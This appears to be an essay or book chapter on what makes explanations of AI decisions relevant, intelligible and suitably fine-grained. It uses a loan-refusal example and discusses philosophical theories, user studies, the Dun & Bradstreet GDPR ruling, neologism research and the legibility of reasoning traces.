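Salmon and Kitcher (1997), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, object that without restrictions on the relevance relation, anything can explain anything. For example, we could define a relation that holds only between the fact that the applicant was born in March and her refusal. "Because you were born in March" would then meet the formal requirements for an answer. Van Fraassen could exclude such relations, but he would then have to say which relations are genuine, the traditional problem that context was supposed to remove.

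Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, replies that Salmon and Kitcher misunderstand the role of context. The worry remains, though, because people in real conversations sometimes select bad relations, such as astrological ones, even if none would select the March relation. *What Are the Pragmatics of Explanation?* (2020) instead criticises the theory's claim that context helps determine whether an explanatory statement is true. Designers can probably leave that dispute to philosophers, since (A) is true on any view and still doesn't help the applicant.

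The objection does matter to a designer who lets receivers decide what is relevant. An applicant convinced that refusals are verdicts on character might get a paragraph about her character, regardless of what the model computed. The obvious remedy is to let the receiver choose the topic and the contrast, and say what kind of fact she can use, such as things she could change by next year. But if she asks about an output, the explanation should give facts that the output depended on. Neither her preferences nor the bank's wish to reassure her can determine which facts those are.

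### Definitions made for AI

Several researchers have tried to define what makes an explanation of an AI system good for a particular person. To compare their definitions, we can suppose the applicant thinks banks look at income and missed payments. Her income is decent and she has never missed a payment. She knows she owes 4,000 euros on her card, but it has never occurred to her that this debt counts too.

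Asher, Paul and Russell (2020), in *Fair and Adequate Explanations*, start from the puzzle that makes someone ask. On their view a person asks why when her beliefs did not lead her to expect the outcome, either because she lacked a belief or because she had a mistaken one. They define a fair and adequate explanation as a set of counterfactuals that meets three conditions:

- if she has overlooked some features, the set contains a change to those features, with the ones she did consider held fixed, that reverses the decision;
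- if she is mistaken about some features, it contains a change to them that reverses the decision;
- if the model depends on a prejudicial factor, such as sex or race, the set reveals this.

All the changes must also stay within some distance of the actual case, because beyond it the counterfactuals are no longer about her.

(F) passes the first condition. It keeps the applicant's income and payment record the same, changes the card balance she had overlooked, and reverses the decision. "With an income of 60,000 euros you would have got the loan" might also be true, but she would still not know that her card balance counts. (A) fails the condition because it changes nothing in her application.

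The third condition concerns true counterfactuals that mislead people. In Asher and colleagues' example, a woman who earns 50,000 euros learns that she would have got a loan if she earned 100,000. It may also be true that a man with her income would have got it. If several changes would each reverse a decision, a bank can report whichever one embarrasses it least. The bank could then truthfully answer the woman's question about money but leave out that a man would have got the loan, which is what she most needed to know.

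But their starting point is too narrow. They say that if the applicant had expected a refusal, she would have had no need to ask why. She might want to know whether the bank's reasons matched her beliefs, but they call this a different question, not a why-question. Yet an applicant who expects the bank to refuse her because of her foreign surname will surely ask why when it does, and she has more at stake than most people who are merely surprised.

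Mahon, Ford and Hackett (2026), in *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs*, also take counterfactual explanations as their model, but argue that a definition must account for the listener's prior belief in each fact an explanation could offer. They use their definition to explore why the outputs of large language models are hard to explain well.

The loan case shows why both parts matter. The original applicant is certain that she owes 4,000 euros, so she learns nothing from "You owe 4,000 euros on your card", even though the refusal depended on it. She doesn't yet believe that her balance made the difference, and she learns this from (F). Novelty alone is not enough either. She had no idea how many loans the bank had used in its test, so (A) is news to her, but the bank would presumably have refused her after a test on one million loans too. Considering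 beliefs about particular facts also helps with the surname case, because an applicant can expect the right outcome and be wrong about what produced it.

Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, appeal to purpose rather than to belief, which the other two accounts use. They hold that an explanation is good to the extent that it enables its audience to draw the inferences a purpose requires. By this test, (F) is a good explanation for an applicant who wants to get the loan next year but a poor one for an applicant who wants to contest the refusal.

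The relevant purpose is the one that matters to whoever is discussing the explanation, which may not be the receiver's. In Nyrup and Robinson's example, Mo's fridge has broken, and he says that Jill would understand it. Whether he is right depends on whether she could repair it, even if she doesn't want to. So when a bank calls its model explainable and a consumer group denies it, they may agree on all the facts but disagree about what applicants should be able to do with an explanation. The definition makes this disagreement explicit but doesn't resolve it.

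On this account, whether (A) is relevant depends on what the receiver wants to know. Nyrup and Robinson describe a hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The clinicians were not interested in what had caused a patient's sepsis, because the treatment was the same whatever the cause, but they wanted to know what data the model used, how its makers had validated it and which decisions it was meant to support. A bank's auditor might want (A) for the same reason.

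Nyrup and Robinson's definition also faces Salmon and Kitcher's objection, which they address with an adapted astrology example. Suppose an AI system predicts that a patient will not recover from a coma, and the only purpose of explaining this is to help the relatives tell a coherent story about the illness, true or not. If the relatives believe in astrology, the position of the stars might then be a good explanation. Nyrup and Robinson accept this, but reply that people hardly ever have this purpose alone, and that giving relatives nothing but a coherent story would arguably be paternalistic. They think even this should remain open to debate, for example when a patient is dying.

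Besold and Uckelman are stricter, requiring an explanation to be at least approximately true, relevant, and useful for more informed action. Their rule is better suited to a bank's explanations, because the bank has an interest in which purpose people treat as important. If that purpose were to satisfy applicants, almost any pleasant sentence would be good enough.

*Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0* (Nyrup, Connelly and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the framework, treats explanation as interaction rather than the transfer of information. This view suits a loan officer talking with a customer better than it suits a letter.

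### What people want to know

Under these definitions, a designer has to find out what a receiver believes and wants. *Information That Matters* reports interviews about this with 24 people from a job agency and a housing complex where mostly retirees live. Each participant heard about one of two systems, an algorithm that predicts people's employment prospects or a health wristband for elderly care, and had to decide whether it should be put into use. For 15 minutes they could ask the interviewer anything, and for another 15 they could also consult a list of typical questions. The interviewer answered aloud in both rounds.

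Their questions covered data, the system's context, how people would use it, and its technical specifications. Those who thought the system was high-risk wanted to know what the people deploying it intended, while those who thought it was low-risk asked more about how it worked. None of the six answers in the loan case is about the bank's intentions. But the interviews were about whether to adopt a system, and someone who has just lost a loan may care more about her own application than about the system's purpose. With 24 participants, the study is better evidence of which questions people ask than of how common those questions are.

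In *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems*, Riveiro and Thill (2022) showed participants scenarios with single outputs from an automated text classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, and asked which explanation they would prefer. One group chose from a list and the other answered in their own words. When the output matched expectations, most people wanted no explanation, and the rest wanted to know which features of the input had led to it. This fits Asher and colleagues' idea that surprise prompts why-questions, although nobody in these scenarios had reason to suspect discrimination.

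When the output was unexpected, participants agreed less about which explanation they wanted. Those who chose from a list showed no clear preference for contrastive explanations, which answer questions like "Why this category and not the one I expected?", although van Fraassen's analysis might lead one to predict it. Those who answered freely slightly favoured an explanation of how the system's internal workings had produced the output. Perhaps surprised users suspected a fault and wanted to know what had gone wrong. The difference between the two groups also suggests that offering a list of explanations partly shapes the preferences it is meant to measure. Moreover, a preference stated in an imagined case doesn't show which explanation would have helped.

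Patients are a harder case because their questions are often about more than the model. In *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, Ploug and Holm (2025) describe a patient who asks why a scan used contrast, a substance that makes blood flow easier to see. A professional might explain how contrast reflects sound waves. That answers the question as worded, but the patient may have wanted to know whether the doctors suspect cancer, or what the side effects are.

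Ploug and Holm list questions that a patient might reasonably ask about an AI-assisted diagnosis, including how good the system is, whether the doctor followed its advice, who developed it and whether the developers had a conflict of interest. One patient is surprised because a neighbour with the same symptoms got a different diagnosis, which is a medical version of the applicant's "Why him and not me?" Another asks whether anyone has validated the system on people like her. Something like (A) would be highly relevant to her if it included which patients the system was tested on.

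Ploug and Holm based this list on reflection about what patients could want, not on a survey, and they expect that many patients will ask for no explanation at all. They also overstate how far current methods explain a system's general behaviour rather than a particular output, since SHAP and counterfactual explanations both address individual cases. Ploug and Holm's main point still holds, because a patient cannot learn why her doctor chose to follow the advice from any calculation on the input features.

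### Irrelevance that nobody notices

Receivers do not always notice that an explanation is irrelevant, so they may not know to ask again. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each followed by an explanation. Some explanations were good, while others did little more than restate the finding. Some of each kind also mentioned brain scans or brain regions that had no bearing on the explanation's logic. Lay readers and students on a neuroscience course found explanations with this added neuroscience more satisfying, especially when the explanations were bad. Neuroscience experts did not find them more satisfying.

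The effect has held up fairly well. *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing* (Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues, 2015) replicated it and found that pictures of brains did not add to it. *The Seductive Allure Is a Reductive Allure* (Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, 2016) found a similar preference in other sciences for explanations that mention smaller parts or more basic processes, even when these are irrelevant. These studies did not ask people to judge AI systems. But a sentence about a model's layers and weights also describes smaller parts, so it might well make a refusal letter more satisfying without making it more relevant.

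People can also accept explanations that have no content, which psychologists call placebic. In an experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), someone asked to go ahead of others at a photocopier. With five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed when given no reason and 94% when given a real one. "Because I have to make copies", which adds no information, worked almost as well as the real reason, with 93% agreeing. With 20 pages, 24% agreed whether they heard no reason or the empty one, and 42% agreed when given the real one. People apparently pay more attention to a reason when agreeing is more inconvenient, so loan applicants may also notice when an explanation is empty.

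Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to algorithms in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Thirty people used a prototype that recommended food, with no explanations, placebic ones or real ones. Placebic explanations produced similar trust to real ones. However, with about ten people per group, the study could easily have missed a difference. Accepting a food recommendation is also a small decision, more like letting someone make five photocopies than twenty.

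Meaningless explanations can also backfire, which is a larger problem for any general claim. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust and Perceived System Accuracy in Intelligent Systems*, found that people underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. Such explanations make people suspicious because they look wrong. But an answer like (A) looks sensible, so the applicant may not notice that it has nothing to do with her case.

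### Saying what did not matter

Explanations can also usefully mention features that did not affect the output. In *Relevant Irrelevance*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2024) generated alterfactual explanations for image classifiers, which change irrelevant features and show that the output stays the same. Their user study suggests that alterfactuals can complement counterfactuals.

For the applicant with the foreign surname, "With any other surname, we would still have refused you" is the most relevant thing the bank could say, because it answers her question, even though it describes a feature that was irrelevant to the output. (F) would not address her suspicion, since a lower balance might have got her the loan even if the bank also penalised her name. To an applicant who had never suspected bias over their surname, the explanation about surnames would be as irrelevant as (A), and it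 would probably alarm them.

An alterfactual also covers only the feature it names. If another variable, such as the neighbourhood score, carries information about where people's families come from, the applicant's background could still have counted against her. To answer her properly, a bank would have to test for that too.

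## Explanations in concepts the receiver lacks (unintelligibility)

An explanation can address exactly what the receiver asked, yet she may not understand it because she lacks a concept it uses. Answer (B) in the loan case, that the applicant's revolving utilisation of 0.8 moved the log-odds by −0.9, concerns the right feature and the right decision, but she can't understand it. The problem is more serious when no person has the concept. Any loan officer can explain revolving utilisation to her, but nobody can explain a pattern that only the model has picked up. A more puzzling case is when a language model writes out its reasoning in everyday words and people still can't follow it.

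### Concepts that other people have

A doctor could tell the patient that "intraepithelial" means within the layer of cells that covers or lines an organ, and for many purposes that would be enough. Revolving utilisation also takes only a sentence to explain. Log-odds would take a short lesson on probability and logarithms, and it seems unreasonable to require that of a loan applicant. An explanation designer can often make the lesson unnecessary by choosing other words.

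European law addresses who must make this effort. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them, and the Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman known as CK a contract for 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring company, found her insufficiently creditworthy. When the Austrian data protection authority ordered the scoring company to explain, the company pleaded trade secrecy and lost in court.

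The company told CK her score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". An Austrian court found that this did not enable her to understand how the score had come about, although most people would understand the words. The explanation also didn't fit the outcome, since the information she received showed that her credit standing was very good.

A second Austrian court asked an expert what information CK should get. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert added a list of scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could check all this. This information resembles answer (D), the table of 214 contributions, with the formula added.

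The Court of Justice took another view, starting from the word "meaningful", which differs between the language versions of the regulation. The Dutch and Portuguese words mean roughly "useful", the Romanian one means "relevant", and the German and English ones can mean that the information is intelligible or that it is valuable. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so an explanation must be both relevant and intelligible. It also considered the purpose of the right to an explanation. People can't effectively use their right to contest such a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it.

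The judges concluded from this that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The person must be able to understand which of her data the company used. The Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must also understand "how they have been used". A company can't use the complexity of its calculations as an excuse. For credit profiles, the judges suggested that it might be enough to tell people to what extent different data would have changed the result.

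Explanation (F) is of this kind, since it tells the applicant that she would have got the loan with a card balance of 1,500 euros. The judges left it to the Austrian court to decide whether such an explanation would be enough in CK's case. An explanation in this form is not guaranteed to be understood. Few customers, for example, would understand the earlier counterfactual rule about a checking-account value above 0.50.

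*Explaining Credit Scores*, a commentary on the ruling, objects that mathematical methods can condense complex systems into forms that consumers, or at least experts, can understand, and that the Court makes this impossible by denying access to the formula. The objection is partly unfair. The judges held that a formula alone is not a sufficient explanation, but a company may still supply one as well, and a company that claims trade secrecy must show the protected information to the supervisory authority or a court. The commentary is right, however, that someone acting for CK may understand an explanation that she cannot. A consumer organisation's statistician might find more to contest in the formula than in any plain summary of it.

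### Concepts that nobody has yet

The ruling takes for granted that someone can put a model's workings simply. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim doubt that our present words are up to it. Their position paper, *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), argues roughly as follows:

1. People and machines form different concepts. Some machine concepts have no human counterpart, some human concepts have no machine counterpart, and even those that seem to match probably differ on closer inspection.
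2. Understanding and controlling a machine both require people and machines to communicate concepts to each other.
3. Existing words do this badly. A machine concept may have no word at all, and if researchers borrow a human word for it, they will tend to assume that it means what the word means.
4. People who need to discuss an unfamiliar concept efficiently coin a word for it, which they can then combine with all the words they already have.

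Researchers should coin new words (neologisms) for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that they want machines to learn.

For the first premise, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim cite a move that surprised experts: move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, a leading player. They suppose that AlphaGo may have based the move on a general pattern that people had not thought of and still don't understand. For the third, they cite a "sentiment neuron", a single unit in a neural network whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. They suggest that a new label for the unit would have reminded everyone that the concept it encodes probably differs from our concept of sentiment.

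One objection is that people don't need a new word for every new thing they learn, because a longer description in old words will do. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim largely grant this. They accept that a description may be possible for any concept, but say it might be long and cumbersome, as if we had to describe a house every time we wanted to mention one. That is a good reason to coin words, but it weakens the claim in their title, because it implies that existing vocabulary is inconvenient rather than inadequate. A long description could be enough for an applicant who needs to understand one decision, but it would be impractical for a researcher who discusses the same model every day.

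Another possible reply is that larger models will come to share our concepts without help. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim answer that superhuman machines will probably widen the gap, because by definition we don't yet know how to do what they do. This doesn't quite follow, because superhuman performance can come from speed or fewer mistakes as well as from new concepts. A pocket calculator, for example, is far better than any person at long multiplication and uses no concept that people lack. Someone would have to look inside a machine to find out whether its performance comes from new concepts.

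### Teaching new words to machines

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also tried the idea out by adding one new word to the vocabulary of Gemma, a Google model. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and they adjusted only the new word's numbers, using pairs of preferred and rejected answers to prompts that contained the word. Because they changed nothing else in the model, Gemma behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word.

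One neologism concerned length. On the test instructions, standard Gemma never wrote the requested 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words. Many more of its answers met the limits when the new word replaced "ensure" in "ensure that the response is…". Another neologism stood for diversity. In its test, Gemma had to guess repeatedly which number from 1 to 9 was correct. Random guesses would find the number within ten attempts 69% of the time, since 1 − (8/9)¹⁰ ≈ 0.69. Gemma mostly guessed 5 or 7, so even 100 attempts gave it only about a 20% chance. The new word made its guesses much more varied, which greatly improved its chances.

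In both experiments a machine learned a human concept. An explanation requires the reverse, that a human learn a machine's concept, and Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim tried this in only one experiment. They had Gemma score its own answers and trained a new word on the contrast between the best and the worst, so that the word stood for whatever Gemma rates as good. Gemma answered effusively when asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "good" in this sense, and refused when asked for one that was extremely "not good". It gave the two kinds of answer average scores of 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5, a modest difference. A person could learn something about Gemma's standards from this, but she would have to work it out from examples. The new word lets her refer to the concept, but the researchers note that this doesn't mean she understands it.

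A follow-up study looked for a way to get definitions. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery, refusal and wrong answers, in a small version of Gemma 3. They then asked the model what each word meant, and had a stronger model condense its replies to twelve such questions into one description. To test a description, they put it into the prompt in place of the word and measured

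share of gap closed = (score with description − usual score) / (score of training examples − usual score)

A result of 100% means the description changes the model's answers as much as the training examples would suggest. On average, the new words closed 92% of the gap and the model's own descriptions of them closed 83%, so the descriptions reproduced much of the words' effect. A word that made the model overuse "like" closed the whole gap, but its description closed only 32%. The first single-word synonym the model offered closed just 25% on average.

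Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained a word to produce single-sentence answers, and Gemma listed "lack" among its synonyms. Asking Gemma to "Give me a lack answer" cut its answers from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The training examples averaged 1.2 sentences, so "lack" closed about 65% of the gap. It also worked on another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms. No English speaker would guess that a lack answer is a short one, so a receiver who met the word in an explanation would be baffled or, worse, read it in its ordinary sense.

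This also shows a limit of their test, which checks whether a description works on the model, not whether it informs a person. The description for "wrong answer" closed 127% of the gap, but its instructions were to answer with a random word or string of characters, leave sentences incomplete and perhaps misspell things. The training examples were intentionally incorrect answers. Someone who relied on the description would probably look out for gibberish and might miss a fluent but false answer. No people took part as learners, so the study gives no direct evidence of what anyone would have understood.

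### Teaching new concepts to grandmasters

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to teach people a machine's concepts. It studies AlphaZero, a program that plays chess better than any person. Earlier researchers had found traces of familiar ideas, such as king safety, in chess programs. According to Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, Schut and colleagues instead developed one process to discover concepts in AlphaZero that were new to people but teachable, and another to teach them to four grandmasters. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim report that the teaching succeeded and conclude that the concepts were alien but learnable.

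Four people is a very small sample. If the teaching worked for only 47% of such players, it would still succeed with all four about one time in twenty (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The result is therefore compatible with a method that fails half the time. It does establish that such learning is possible, since even one clear success would show that.

The choice of players also limits the result, since all four had won a world title in classical, blitz or women's classical chess. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim think this choice was sensible and cite the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that people learn best things just beyond what they can do unaided. World champions are closest to AlphaZero's level. A club player might need years of study before being able to learn the same concepts, and most people who receive AI explanations are more like the club player, or someone who has never played. So a concept can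 be new to all of humanity and learnable by a few experts, who could then perhaps teach it to others. Everyone else would know of it only as something other people understand, as with the word "intraepithelial".

### Plain words that readers cannot follow

Reasoning models are language models that write a long text, often full of plans, doubts and second thoughts, before answering. The text reads like a person thinking aloud, and users increasingly treat it as an explanation. Researchers have tested whether people can follow it, in two different senses of "follow".

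Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, asked whether readers can tell which sentences influenced later ones. Two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, solved 15 simple mathematics problems. The researchers then deleted one earlier sentence from a model's text at a time and had the model write a later sentence again. In their notation, sentence s_c influences sentence s_t if

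M(q, text before s_t) ≉ M(q, the same text without s_c)

where M(…) is the next sentence the model writes, q is the problem, and ≉ means that the two sentences differ in meaning. A language model judged the difference, and the researchers kept only clear cases. They did not test the sentence immediately before s_t, because without it the model would simply write that sentence again.

Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions each. Every question showed four earlier sentences, exactly one of which had influenced a marked later sentence. It also showed what the model would have written without the influential sentence. Participants could earn a bonus for good results. They picked the right sentence 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, a difference of about two questions per person on average. Neither education nor experience with AI made a difference. When at least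 half of the participants agreed on an answer, that answer was right only about 40% of the time.

In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The marked sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," though most readers would probably pick the earlier sentence that mentions sprints of 60 metres. Without the "Hmm" sentence, the model would have gone on to write about what it should find first. It could presumably do without the earlier mention of 60 metres because the problem itself gave the figure.

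The test can miss an influence when a text contains the same fact twice. Deleting either mention may change nothing, so neither counts as an influence, although the model might need one of them. The test also doesn't measure whether a reader can follow the reasoning, and a reader who gets the question about James wrong can still follow his arithmetic. Levy and colleagues showed that people can't tell from these texts which parts influenced the model. This is a serious defect for someone who wants to know how the model reached its answer, but a much smaller one for someone who only wants to check the sum.

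Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how well they could follow texts that accompanied answers to questions about which events happened at the same time. There were four groups of 25 people, and each group read one kind of text. Participants also rated how demanding the task was.

| Text | "I could follow each step without confusion" | Mental demand |
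|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1's own reasoning | 3.46 | 4.65 |
| Summary of it by another model | 4.54 | 2.87 |
| Explanation of it by another model | 4.28 | 2.92 |
| Correct steps written by an algorithm | 4.84 | 2.31 |

People rated the raw reasoning lowest on every measure of interpretability. But when Bhambri and colleagues trained smaller models on the four kinds of text, three of the four models answered most accurately after training on the raw reasoning. Models trained on the algorithm's tidy steps did poorly.

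These ratings measure how well people felt they had followed, and the sprint questions give reason not to take that feeling at face value. Participants also rated how well the reasoning agreed with the facts supplied, not whether it described how DeepSeek-R1 arrived at its answer. The best-rated text didn't come from a language model's reasoning. A designer who relied on these ratings alone might replace a hard but informative text with an easy one that has little to do with the model.

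Training may partly determine how legible a model's reasoning is. *R2IF* (2026) presents a training method meant to make a model's reasoning match its decisions when it chooses which software tools to use. Eight evaluators looked at five tasks each and gave the resulting texts 4.83 out of 5 for comprehensibility, compared with 3.15 for the same small model without this training. A version trained with only a yes-or-no reward scored 2.73, lower than the untrained model. This hints that training on results alone can make reasoning harder to read, but the evidence is weak because there were only eight evaluators and the researchers were testing their own method.

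Human readers are slow and expensive, so some researchers use automated measures instead. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes measuring a text's length, repetitions and changes of direction, and checking whether a weaker model can take over halfway and finish the reasoning. This last test seems a fair measure of whether one model can use another's text, which matters if weak models are to supervise strong ones. It is a doubtful measure of legibility to people, because two different models both took "lack" to mean brevity when no human reader would.

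### Unintelligibility in principle

Some of what an advanced AI system does might be beyond us even if researchers coined all the words they needed and models wrote as clearly as they could. Yampolskiy (2019) argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* that this is bound to happen. His first claim, unexplainability, is that for certain decisions no explanation can be both 100% accurate and comprehensible. His second, incomprehensibility, is that for certain decisions no human could completely understand any 100% accurate explanation.

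He illustrates unexplainability with a mortgage application that a neural network evaluates using a hundred features. An explanation with all hundred features and all the network's weights would be of little use to anyone. One with only the top two features would be inaccurate, he says, because the other 98 also contributed. He supports this with a result about compression. There are 1,024 strings of ten binary digits but only 512 of nine, so no method can shorten every ten-digit string to nine digits without losing information. An explanation must be shorter than the model to be useful, so he infers that some decisions cannot be usefully explained without losing information.

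Yampolskiy's mathematics is sound but shows less than he wants. It proves that some strings cannot be compressed, but not that the decisions people ask about are among them. A more basic problem is that he treats incomplete explanations as inaccurate. (F) leaves out nearly everything in the bank's model and is still entirely accurate, because its only claim is that a lower card balance would have changed the outcome. If "100% accurate" means "complete", no useful explanation of a large model can meet the standard, but neither can most explanations that people give each other.

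Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, emphasizes this last point. He agrees that explanations are lossy compression. Too much information overwhelms people, so explanations must leave out more as models grow, and he doubts that we can expect a satisfactory explanation for every prediction of a model as complex as a brain. But people can explain their actions without inspecting their own neurons. When a boy says that he ate his brother's dessert because his brother stole a sausage from him first, nobody asks for more. Whether an omission does harm depends on the explanation's purpose. The applicant loses nothing she needs if (F) omits 200 features, but an auditor who wants to be sure that the model never discriminates has to worry about what a short explanation omits.

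Yampolskiy argues for incomprehensibility on the grounds that a perfect explanation of a decision would be a proof that it was correct, and proofs can be too long for anyone to survey. A chess program could justify giving up its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in 12 moves. A person might be able to check that proof, but not one a million times as long. The long proof contains more than a person can take in, but the person need not lack any concept, because each step might be as easy as each step of the short one.

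Yampolskiy's other argument does concern concepts. He thinks that understanding takes a certain level of intelligence, and that the gap between a superintelligent system and the smartest adult may be larger than the gap between an adult and a small child. He predicts a barrier for any concept that would require an IQ above 250, because no one has ever scored that high. The number is hard to take seriously, since IQ ranks people against each other and doesn't measure which concepts they can understand. The underlying worry is more reasonable, because a four-year-old can't learn quantum physics, however patient the teacher, and adults may have similar limits. But the four-year-old's failure doesn't show that humans in general can't learn it. Adults also use notation, instruments and one another's work to understand more than they could unaided, and it is hard to say in advance where the limit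 is.

The four grandmasters' results count against the idea that people cannot understand anything a superhuman system has discovered. They can't refute Yampolskiy, because he claims only that certain decisions are incomprehensible and because Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that were teachable. Failed lessons wouldn't prove him right either, since a better teacher might succeed. If sharing a concept means sorting cases alike and drawing the same conclusions, a concept is unintelligible in principle only if no amount of practice would enable anyone to do this. An experiment of this kind could not conclusively establish whether such a concept exists.

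A receiver may not need the concept. Suppose the invented bank replaced its linear model with a large neural network, and part of the network responded to a pattern in people's finances that bankers have no word for. The bank could still change the applicant's card balance, run the network again and tell her what happened. (F) could be as true and as easy to understand as before, even though it wouldn't mention the pattern. This works only if changing a few familiar items on the application would reverse the decision. If the smallest change that reversed it involved small adjustments to thirty features at once, the applicant would understand each item on the list but not what they had in common.

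## Explanations that are too coarse or too fine

An explanation's granularity is how finely it divides up its subject. A list of thirty small adjustments is too fine. In the loan case, answer (C), "Your financial behaviour", is too coarse, so the applicant might start saving more when she should have paid off her card. Answer (D) is too fine because it lists 214 contributions and leaves her to find the important one.

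Dividing a cause too finely can also hide it. Suppose another bank's model records card utilisation separately for each of the past twelve months, and each month contributes −0.075 to an applicant's log-odds, lowering them by 0.9 in total. A single late payment that contributes −0.3 would still come top of the table, and she would probably conclude that her card utilisation hardly mattered. If the bank added the twelve months together, card utilisation would come first, although the model would be the same.

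A heat map can be too fine and too coarse at once. It colours each pixel of a picture by how much that pixel contributed to the model's output. If a classifier labels a photograph "expensive" and the heat map highlights a red sports car, the map divides the picture into thousands of pixels but can't show whether "car", "red" or "sporty" mattered, because all three occupy the same pixels. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, notes that people tend to read a highlighted area in terms of their usual concepts. If the area contains a shovel, they assume the model recognised a shovel, but it may have used the shovel's colour, its shape or some complicated mixture. The map still correctly shows where the model's evidence was. To find out what the evidence was, someone would have to edit the photograph to make the car blue or replace it with a red van, then run the model again.

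### The pigeon and the scarlet target

Philosophers judge how specific an explanation should be by the principle of proportionality, under which a cause should be neither more nor less specific than its effect requires. In the usual example, from Stephen Yablo, a pigeon trained to peck at red things of any shade pecks at a scarlet target. "Because it was red" seems a better explanation than "because it was scarlet", which wrongly suggests that the pigeon wouldn't have pecked at a crimson target. "Because it was coloured" is too general, since the pigeon ignores blue targets. *Proportionality and Causal Dependence* describes the principle's aim as representing the full range of ways in which the effect depends on the cause.

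By this test even (F) is slightly too fine. Suppose again that the applicant missed the bank's cut-off by 0.6. With a weight of −1.8, her utilisation had to fall by 0.6 / 1.8 ≈ 0.33, from 0.8 to about 0.47, which is a balance of about 2,330 euros. She would indeed have got the loan with a balance of 1,500 euros, just as the pigeon did peck at a scarlet target, but citing that figure might lead her to repay 2,500 euros when about 1,670 would do. "With a card balance of 2,330 euros or less" is proportional to the refusal. If she had asked about her exact score instead, every euro would have made a difference, and the exact balance would have been the right cause to cite.

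The test chooses between variables that someone has to supply. In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, Franklin-Hall (2016) argues that the interventionist account, on which causes are things whose manipulation would change the effect, lacks effective constraints on which variables to consider. Take a variable with only two values, scarlet and cyan. The pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so this variable matches its behaviour as well as "red or not red" does, and the test does not favour "red". Alternatively, Franklin-Hall argues, the account recommends explanations at such a high level that they are nearly empty. An extreme case would be "The target had whatever makes this pigeon peck".

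Defenders of proportionality can reply that the values of a variable should cover every colour the pigeon might meet. Scarlet and cyan leave out crimson and green, so they don't qualify. This seems to answer the first half of the objection well, but not the second, because "whatever makes this pigeon peck" also covers every colour. *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher-level causation and explanation* (2023) concedes that proportionality, though intuitive, has been hard to state clearly and consistently. *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* connects the choice of grain to the goals of the people who use a causal claim. They often say "smoking causes lung cancer" without saying how many cigarettes it takes.

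The designer of an AI explanation chooses its variables, and that choice can matter as much as the model does. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) explained the same scene classifier twice by the same method, using concept labels from two collections of pictures. With one collection, the main concepts behind "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard. With the other, they were plaything and road. The paper also used a method that names individual units inside the network, and 60 of 123 units got very different names from the two collections. One unit was named "pool table" with the first collection and "horse" with the second. A test of proportionality could pick the best concept in either collection, but it couldn't reveal that a better one was missing from both.

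### Deeper explanations

Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, applies the interventionist account to AI. On this account an explanation consists of a generalisation that shows what happens in other cases. The definition, which Buijsman takes from the philosopher James Woodward, says roughly that a generalisation G and a fact X = x explain an outcome Y = y if three things hold:

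- G and the statement of the outcome are at least approximately true;
- G gives the outcome y when X is set to x;
- for some other value x′, G correctly gives a different outcome y′.

For the applicant, let X be her utilisation and Y the bank's decision, and let G be the rule that the bank approves her if her utilisation is at most 0.47 and everything else stays the same. Then x = 0.8 gives refusal and x′ = 0.3 gives approval. (F) states only the second case. Buijsman likewise criticises counterfactual tools in general for presenting a single case with a different outcome and no rule that covers a range of cases. (C) contains neither a rule nor a second case, so on this definition it is not an explanation, even a shallow one.

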